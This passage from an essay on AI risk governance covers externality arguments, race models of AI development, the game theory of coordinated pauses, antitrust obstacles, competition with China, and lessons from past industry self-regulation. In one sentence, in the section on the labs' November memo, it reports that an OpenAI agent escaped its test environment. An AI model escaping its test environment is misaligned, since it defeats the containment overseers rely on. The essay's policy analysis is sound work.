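Much of the gap between this result and Jones's comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner's figures correspond to a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. In their equations, that makes a year of life worth roughly 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's. Using Jones's value of life in their main case would raise the limit more than fiftyfold, to about 16 per cent. Because the limit is so sensitive to one doubtful number, it is not much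 use as a safety standard.

The imaginary firm would accept any risk up to 20 per cent. That limit is too high by most of these calculations, but if AI doubled the human lifespan, it would be stricter than Jones's limit of 29 per cent. The externality argument shows that a firm's choice is not based on what is best for everyone. Whether the firm takes too much risk or too little depends on how much good the AI would do.

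The benefits may also arrive later than in these models. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that "weak links", the tasks that machines still cannot do, will hold back growth until nearly all of them are automated. But weak links make harm easier, since someone who uses AI to break a single link, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage. Much of the danger might therefore come before most of the growth.

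The case for spending more on safety is stronger than the case for any particular limit on risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In his main case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years. Spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of money could remove more than half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent.

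Jones then ran the calculation 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he considered reasonable. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, mostly where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The average depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not a measurement. But he gave no weight to future generations, and counting them would raise the figures. In a February 2026 talk, Jones said that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1 per cent of American GDP, was easy to justify, and that AI labs "do not internalize the risks to all of us". The imaginary firm would pay at most $10 billion to remove a risk that costs everyone else $80 trillion.

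### The builders would die too

A factory owner can live upwind of the smoke, but an AI executive has no way to avoid human extinction. This might seem to place the risk on the people who create it. Passengers are rightly glad that the pilot is on the same plane, because a pilot who shares their danger has a reason to fly safely.

Passengers would be less glad that their pilot shares the danger if the airline had offered the pilot $4 billion to land in fog. A founder who owns 2 per cent of the imaginary firm is in that position, since 2 per cent of the $200 billion gain is $4 billion. The founder faces the same 1 per cent chance of death as everyone else but stands to gain far more. Sharing a danger gives people a reason to avoid risks that are bad for them personally, but it does not make them take the other 8 billion lives into account.

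The objection still has some force, because $4 billion means little to someone who already has $10 billion. On Jones's account, the rich should be less willing than the poor to gamble their lives for higher consumption. A founder who cared only about comfort and survival might be more careful than the public. But some founders want other things, such as fame or the achievement itself, and an old founder might hope that AI will arrive in time to extend his life. He could reasonably accept a gamble that would be terrible for a child. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the heads of the leading labs have an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, though they base this on the heads' public appearances and careers rather than on measurement.

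Fear of extinction may not make people prudent either. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that people facing extinction risk become more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it. Someone who doubts that humanity will survive to 2050 has less reason to make sacrifices now for benefits that would come then.

### Bargaining with eight billion people

Ronald Coase, Pigou's most famous critic, objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) to how economists following Pigou treated harms such as factory smoke. He argued that the people affected could sometimes settle the matter themselves. Suppose that smoke does $100 of damage to a laundry, and that a filter would cost the factory $60. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter because that is cheaper than paying for the damage. If the factory has a right to make smoke,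 the laundry can offer it $80 to install the filter, and both will be better off. As long as bargaining costs nothing, the factory installs the filter in either case, without a tax or a regulator.

The same bargain looks extremely attractive in the case of the trillion-dollar firm. The firm expects to make $190 billion from its project, so it should agree to stop for a little more than that, or about $24 from each person on earth, each of whom would pay up to $10,000 to avoid the risk. But nobody could collect the money. Each person would be just as safe if the others paid, which is Samuelson's problem again, and reaching 8 billion people might well cost more than $24 a head. If the scheme did work, other firms would have a reason to announce dangerous projects and wait for an offer.

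Giving everyone a right to safety would cause the opposite problem, because the firm would then need consent from 8 billion people. A version of the project with a risk of 0.001 per cent would be worth doing, and fair compensation would be $10 per person. But anyone could hold out for $10 billion, and a few dozen people doing so would be enough to stop the project. Future generations could neither pay the firm to stop nor sell it their consent.

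Governments could bargain for their citizens, which would cut the number of parties to about 200. But a government that can bind a firm to the resulting agreement is already exercising outside control. Coase accepted that regulation might work better than bargaining where a harm affects many people. He objected to economists who compared a flawed market with a perfect government, and he wanted them to count the costs of regulation as well. Private bargaining is extremely poorly suited to extinction risk, but his warning against assuming a perfect government still applies.

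### Innovators' small share of the benefits

Externalities can be good as well as bad. In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators since the Second World War had captured only 2.2 per cent of the value they created. *What a Bargain!* (2004), on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, describes this as society paying $2.20 for every $100 of benefit. If AI is similar, companies may build too little of it, and the public could lose far more from restraints on them than the companies would.

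This is a serious correction to the worked example, which counted only the firm's own gain. If $200 billion is 2.2 per cent of the total, the whole benefit is about $9.1 trillion. Humanity should then accept a risk of up to 0.11 per cent instead of 0.0025 per cent, so the range in which the firm is too reckless shrinks considerably. A 1 per cent risk is still far too high, since it costs $80 trillion. It would be justified only if the firm captured less than 0.25 per cent of the value it created, about a ninth of Nordhaus's estimate. His figure is also an average over decades of ordinary innovation, and AI companies might keep a larger or smaller share.

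Nordhaus suggested that innovators carry on despite receiving so little partly because they are too optimistic about their prospects. Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004) adds that fame makes up for some of the missing money. If these explanations are right, low rewards probably deter builders less than one would expect from the 2.2 per cent figure. Both explanations also fit the private technological ambition that worried Wiener and Joy, and someone who is optimistic about a project's rewards may also underestimate its dangers.

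Nordhaus's estimate also applies to safety research, because a method for keeping AI systems under control is an innovation. Most of its value would go to people who never buy anything from its inventor, including rivals' customers and people not yet born. Fame is a weaker incentive for this work, because the public rarely gives anyone credit for preventing an accident. Companies are therefore likely to underinvest in safety even more than in AI itself, which is one argument for public funding of the research.

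## Rivalry that punishes restraint

Even a company that cared as much about strangers' lives as about its profits would have to consider its competitors. It would lose customers by spending extra months on testing, and the delay might make nobody safer if another company released something equally dangerous in the meantime. So whether it is careful depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions like this, has two versions of the problem, and a remedy that works in one fails in the other.

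### Two firms and two games

Imagine two AI companies, A and B, which must each decide whether to test a new model thoroughly or hurry it out. If both test, they share the market equally and each can expect to earn $50 billion. If only one hurries, it takes most of the market and earns $70 billion, while the other earns $10 billion. If both hurry, they still share the market equally, but the likely accidents reduce their earnings to $30 billion each. In the table, A's earnings come first.

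| | B tests | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| **A hurries** | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

If B tests, A earns 70 by hurrying and 50 by testing. If B hurries, A earns 30 by hurrying and 10 by testing. A therefore earns more by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both hurry and earn 30 each, when they could have earned 50 each if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does.

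Better information would not help these firms. If A's directors had proof that B was testing, they would know only that they could now earn $70 billion by hurrying. With a fine of $25 billion for hurrying, however, a firm would earn $45 billion by hurrying alone and $5 billion if both hurried, so testing would pay better whatever the other firm did.

Now suppose hurrying alone is worth only 40, perhaps because customers distrust untested models or because the directors fear an accident so much that they count the risk as a heavy loss.

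| | B tests | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 50, 50 | 10, 40 |
| **A hurries** | 40, 10 | 30, 30 |

A now prefers to test if B tests, but still prefers to hurry if B hurries. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer together but may each run after a hare instead. Each firm will test if it is confident enough that the other will. With these numbers, A should test only if it puts that chance above two-thirds. At 60 per cent it should hurry, even though both firms would be better off if both tested. An inspector whom both firms trusted could solve the problem without punishing anyone.

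A fine would work in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, while inspection alone would work only in the stag hunt. An authority that does not know which game the companies are playing is therefore safer with the power to punish.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which caution slows teams down and, like real companies, they can choose any amount of it. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

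A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ describes the technology. When it is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Suppose two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 1, each know neither their own capability nor the other's. If both choose the same safety *s*, each wins half the time. If one then lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. A win is worth *s*, so this adds *s*ε to its expected payoff. But its AI is also more likely to fail in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which subtracts ε/2. Lowering safety therefore raises a team's expected payoff as long as *s* is above one half. If both teams start from complete safety,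 they keep lowering it in turn until both reach one half. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing its choice alone.

The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent. Each team has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the winner's AI has a 50 per cent chance of working, so each team's expected value is 1/4. It would have been 1/2 if both had stayed completely safe, so the two teams have harmed themselves as well as everyone else.

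For any number of teams in this state of ignorance, the equilibrium is *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity make disaster likelier, and a greater role for skill makes it less likely. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
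|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, disaster is more likely when both teams know both capabilities. Suppose they do in the first row, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety is above Δ, the weaker team can still win by being more reckless, and it will, because at *e* = 1 losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to Δ. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is one third, so the average safety is also one third, and disaster follows 67 per cent of the time. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win, but two teams that know they are evenly matched take almost no precautions.

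This result concerns knowledge of rivals' progress. It doesn't count against having inspectors check rivals' precautions, because the teams in the model cannot make agreements that inspectors could verify. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could escape the equilibrium by agreement, and that building trust, sharing discoveries or merging would make the race less dangerous.

The result depends on several assumptions: the most capable reckless team wins outright, the winner takes everything, skipping precautions always saves time, and each team chooses only once. If safety work also made a model more useful, as it sometimes does, caution would slow a team down less.

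Later models relax some of these assumptions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, lets a small advantage raise the chance of victory without guaranteeing it. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more. Information can raise or lower the danger, since rivals who discover they are close compete harder, while a team that finds itself well ahead can relax. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, spreads the race over many rounds. The firms that ignore safety win when victory is near, often at society's expense. If victory is distant, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions, and rules that always demanded caution would do harm. Rivalry is thus a reason for outside control mainly when the prize is large, close and hard to share. Those who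 expect superintelligence soon believe that AI meets all three conditions.

### The companies on their own position

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes both remarks and contrasts them with the 2023 open letter that asked every lab to stop training its most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal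 agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Their employers said much the same in September. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time to work on safety without losing their commercial advantage. In an interview published the same day, Altman said that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside to deal with the risks (Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

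A month later Altman spoke more bluntly to his own staff. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported the meeting, and the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026) summarised that report. The three possible endgames were an international inspectorate like the one for atomic energy, a merger of the main labs, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Altman preferred the inspectorate and opposed the single company, but he said OpenAI could not give up ground to competitors such as Anthropic while it waited for everyone to coordinate. In the race model, a merger would remove the danger entirely, because a team without rivals has no reason to cut corners, but it would also leave one organisation holding the technology.

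In their November memo on limits to superintelligence, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued that all labs should share the limits so that cautious ones would not fall behind. They said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check that labs obeyed the limits or what would happen to a lab that broke them. The proposal therefore offers labs no assurance that their rivals will comply and no means of enforcement. OpenAI also favours a common measure of capability and has published its own scores. By the logic of the race model, publishing scores before the limits bind anyone could make matters worse, because closely matched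 rivals would know how close they were.

These statements sound like a stag hunt, in which each company is ready to be careful if the others are. But they are weak evidence of one, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to slow down and would lose nothing by saying so. The companies' actions are more informative. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's six-week training delay both went ahead without any agreement, so rivalry does not rule out all restraint. Both were modest, though. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, and thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The companies seem able to take small precautions alone, but say they need others to join them in taking large ones.

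### The law against agreeing to slow down

American competition law makes it hard for the companies to sign a contract to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. For most agreements between competitors, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition, a test known as the rule of reason. But they automatically treat a few kinds as illegal, including agreements to limit output, and a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

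An agreement among AI companies to hold back may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the risk is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not their customers. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides.

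The legal danger also rises with the strength of the agreement. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a lab pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other labs then pause work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is small, but any of them can carry on, so the prisoner's dilemma remains. A contract with inspections and penalties could solve the dilemma, but it would also prove that the labs agreed to restrict output. A middle version, in which each lab separately hires the same auditor to run the tests and trigger the pauses, is easier to defend, though a failed test at one firm would still hold back another firm's products.

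Within a week of Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders' public agreement with the essay amounted to an illegal pact that made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that their lead lawyer said AI "could kill us all" if safety were left to private agreements between profit-seeking companies, which is close to the argument for outside control.

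Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and exemptions at once (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

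Their suspicion has a basis. One of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most of the experts oppose an antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance, such as a Justice Department letter telling companies in advance how it views a particular plan. Such guidance might be enough in a stag hunt, where companies mainly need to see one another's precautions, but it would be less useful in a prisoner's dilemma, which calls for penalties.

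A law requiring developers to stop at defined levels of danger would largely remove the antitrust problem, because developers who stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Competition law therefore strengthens the case for outside control by blocking the main private alternative.

### The lead over China

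An American law could stop every American company from hurrying but leave Chinese companies free to continue. The world might then get the untested system anyway, a little later and from a government that Americans trust less. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the United States would have chosen to test while China hurried, and would be left with the 10. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown which lets "the least cautious actors catch up" could make everyone less safe. This objection accepts that rivalry punishes restraint and applies the point to countries.

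The force of this argument depends on the size of the lead. In the race model, a team that is far ahead can be careful and still win, so a country can use its lead to work on safety. Suppose American companies are twelve months ahead and a rule slows them by three. They would still be nine months ahead, with safer models. But if making superintelligence safe takes five more years, they would use up their lead long before they finished.

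Amodei answers the objection that rivalry punishes restraint, in Mowshowitz's summary, by saying that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to keep export controls while seeking an agreement with China on safety. Export controls may lengthen the American lead, but they could also make the Chinese government less willing to make any agreement.

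The AI Futures Project thinks a domestic slowdown would be far too short. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The group doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe, even with AI speeding up their work. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. The group would support resuming development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, it would want the United States to proceed as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

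Both sides want to avoid losing to China. They disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. Amodei has suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a markedly better model to develop the next one. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A domestic rule that causes such a short delay is unlikely to let China win by itself, unless the lead over China is very short. It would also do little for safety if the safety work needs many years.

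The same two games would arise in an international agreement, but no authority above the players could impose a fine. If China's leaders believe that a reckless system could escape their control too, the game may be a stag hunt, and reliable inspection could be enough. If they think the Americans are exaggerating the danger, they will expect hurrying alone to bring them the 70 in the first table, and inspection would only confirm that the Americans had slowed down.

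## Promises of self-restraint and how they have fared

Frontier developers have made many promises of restraint since 2023. The argument for outside control depends on the premise that developers will abandon such promises once keeping them becomes expensive, but some industries have policed themselves well. American nuclear operators did so after 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The chemical industry tried something similar ten years later and achieved much less.

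Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that a whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. The industry therefore has a reason to make rules that each firm has a reason to break. Suppose a precaution would cost one firm $60 million and prevent an accident that would cost the industry $1 billion in lost trust. The industry should want the precaution. But a firm that bears a twentieth of the loss would save only $50 million, so it will skip the precaution unless someone can catch and penalize it.

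Four earlier promises differ mainly in who could do that.

| Promise | Who could check | Who could punish a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists' pause on some genetic experiments, 1974 | Colleagues | Nobody formally; funders from 1976 | The pause held |
| Cigarette makers' pledge to put health first, 1954 | Researchers the companies paid | Nobody, until a court ruled in 2006 | Decades of deception |
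| Chemical makers' Responsible Care, 1989 | Each firm itself; outside certifiers from 2005 | A trade association reluctant to expel anyone | No faster cuts in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents |
| Nuclear operators' INPO, 1979 | Visiting inspectors, many from other plants | Company boards, insurers and the state regulator | Much safer plants |

### Asilomar and Cambridge

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would have put genes from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria. Berg's group had no power to enforce the pause, yet researchers appear to have kept to it until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly biologists,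 met at Asilomar. The meeting replaced the pause with precautions that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments, along with bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits.

The biologists who paused had several advantages that AI companies lack. Their pause lasted only seven months, few laboratories could do the work, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Most American biologists also depended on federal grants, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which awarded many of those grants, made similar precautions a condition of its money. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California treated two patients abroad with genetically altered cells, without the required approval. As a result, he lost federal funding and resigned as head of his division.

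The NIH rules did not bind privately funded laboratories, and the public had played no part in writing them. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory for moderately risky experiments, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings in the summer of 1976. The city council obtained a temporary halt to such work and appointed a board of residents to study it. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research, with a few precautions beyond the federal ones. The council made the recommendations law the next month, and they applied to anyone using the technique in the city, whoever funded the work. The residents had judged the danger much as the biologists had, but Harvard could no longer relax the precautions by itself.

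### The cigarette makers' promise

In January 1954, after experiments had linked tobacco tar to cancer in mice, American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research into smoking. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the companies set up their research committee after John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, persuaded their chief executives to support science rather than shun it, because they could fund sceptics and keep the question looking open.

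Cigarette consumption fell by 6 per cent in 1954 and then rose again, according to *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*. The tobacco companies' promise did not prevent the recovery, though it may not have caused it. The US Justice Department sued the companies in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ordered them to publish statements correcting what they had told the public about addiction, "light" cigarettes and other subjects. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* reports that, after years of appeals, the first corrections appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017, almost 64 years after the promise.

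The analogy between tobacco and AI is poor in one respect, because the heads of several AI companies publicly warn about the kind of danger that cigarette companies denied. But an AI company that designs its own safety tests, runs them and decides which results to publish has the same kind of power over the evidence that the research committee gave the cigarette makers. Honest executives would use that power differently, though outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had.

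### Responsible Care

A gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but no targets. Members had to keep reducing waste but could decide by how much, so a firm might comply by using less office paper. Every year each firm graded its own progress and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel firms that persistently ignored the programme, but by the end of the 1990s it had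 expelled none.

The best-known test of the programme is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). It used a federal register to which all but the smallest plants must report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners belong to the association. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme began. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year, then scored every plant by its distance from that norm and every firm by the average of its plants.

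Firms that polluted heavily for their size and sector were more likely to be members, but membership did not make them improve faster. Before 1990, members and non-members cut their total emissions at about the same rate. From 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme acted as a smoke screen, because outsiders could no longer easily tell a careful member from a careless one. The programme may even have helped clean up the rest of the industry by directing critics' attention to non-members.

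The evidence that members did worse than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each firm's relative performance only with its own record, the gap between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members in the early years. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

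Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, followed 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Careful firms might be more likely to join, so they isolated the programme's effect by using regulators' pressure over pollution, which makes firms more likely to join but should not itself change how often their plants have accidents. By this estimate, membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they compared members with similar non-members, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15 per cent on the same baseline. The smaller effect was still worth $180 million a year.

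A likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant, while steady pollution mostly harms other people. If so, AI companies' promises should work best against failures that immediately embarrass the company, such as a chatbot that insults customers, and worst against a small chance of a disaster that would harm everyone.

The association later tried to make its promise more credible. Andrew King reports in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that after the study it introduced outside verification and a system for disciplining laggards, and that early signs were good. Outside certification became compulsory in 2005, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third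 party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136. The promise was too vague for auditors to add much, because they examined firms' management systems and did not hold firms to any level of emissions.

The association had also let a panel of outsiders watch its work, but abolished the panel in 2000. *Environmental Ethics*, an essay by someone who served on the panel for seven years, concludes that self-regulation can achieve some of what government regulation does, but not nearly enough.

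### The nuclear operators and their regulator

Nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. One of its founders told the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation". INPO was supposed to demand more than the law required. It sends teams that include experienced staff from other operators to every plant, and rates what they find. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, calls its process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (quoted by Camacho in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

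According to slides on INPO hosted by CSIS, a Washington think tank, a bad rating costs a utility money because it affects the plant's insurance premium and coverage. INPO can also take its complaint to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to new executives or a shutdown. Some members resisted during the first five years, and the industry responded by giving INPO more authority.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power, but according to King and Lenox, it has twice passed its findings on a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which ordered one shutdown. They quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied both industries and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could be frank with its members partly because they knew it could go to the NRC if they ignored it. The NRC also kept up its own inspections and did not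 routinely substitute INPO's, as *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found.

Devanney, a critic of the NRC, credits insurance instead. Under American law, all nuclear operators help pay the damages when one of them has a serious accident, and a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. This probably explains why operators wanted a strict inspector. But the regulator also mattered, since INPO turned to the NRC when persuasion failed.

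INPO's success came with a loss of openness. GAO found about twelve occasions in two years when the NRC did not issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's reports are confidential, so the public learned less than it otherwise would have. Membership may not last either. A club of established firms works only as long as new firms have a reason to join, and Camacho reports that several nuclear start-ups are now reluctant to do so.

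Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, William Reilly, a co-chair of the presidential commission on the spill, wanted a similar body for oil drilling, "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010)). Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* favored the idea but noted that oil companies compete, guard technical secrets and have to worry about antitrust law, whereas nuclear utilities were mostly regulated monopolies. AI companies resemble the nuclear operators in being few and sharing a reputation, but they are more like the oil companies in their rivalry and secrecy.

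### OpenAI's board

OpenAI's founders wrote their promise into the company's structure. A nonprofit board controlled the commercial business, had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive. The company warned investors that it would be wise to think of their money as a donation.

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

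OpenAI's board had the legal power to punish and used it, but the employees and computers that made the company valuable could have ended up at Microsoft, leaving the directors with nothing to control. A licensing authority would not have had this weakness, because its rules would also have applied to the staff at Microsoft.

Altman's firing was an imperfect test of a safety promise, though. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but because it had lost trust in Altman rather than because it was worried about the safety of a product. The old board had also explained its decision very badly, and a better prepared one might have kept more of the staff on its side.

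Six months later, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who left, argued in the Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments had to start building effective rules (Toner and McCauley, 2024, *AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI's Board*). They had joined the board believing that OpenAI's structure might work, and thought that if any company could govern itself, it would have been this one. They lost the fight, so they are not neutral witnesses, and one company's crisis cannot prove a rule about all companies. But OpenAI had given its board far more formal power over profit than its rivals had given theirs, so the failure is stronger evidence than an ordinary boardroom defeat would be.

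A second promise failed around the same time. In July 2023 OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its existing computing power over four years to a team working on the control of superintelligence. The team's leaders resigned in May 2024 and the company disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Nobody outside the company could have checked whether it was keeping the pledge, or done anything if it was not.

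### Safety frameworks that bend

The companies' most detailed promises are their safety frameworks, documents that name dangerous capabilities and the precautions each would require. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, promising to pause training more capable models if its precautions fell behind. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies meeting in Seoul promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish such frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves. Elon Musk's xAI missed its own deadline for the final version of its framework by about three months and suffered no penalty.

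The frameworks have since become more conditional. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly, and to make it only if the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave up its guarantee to pause, citing the speed of its competitors, and promised regular public reports on risk instead.

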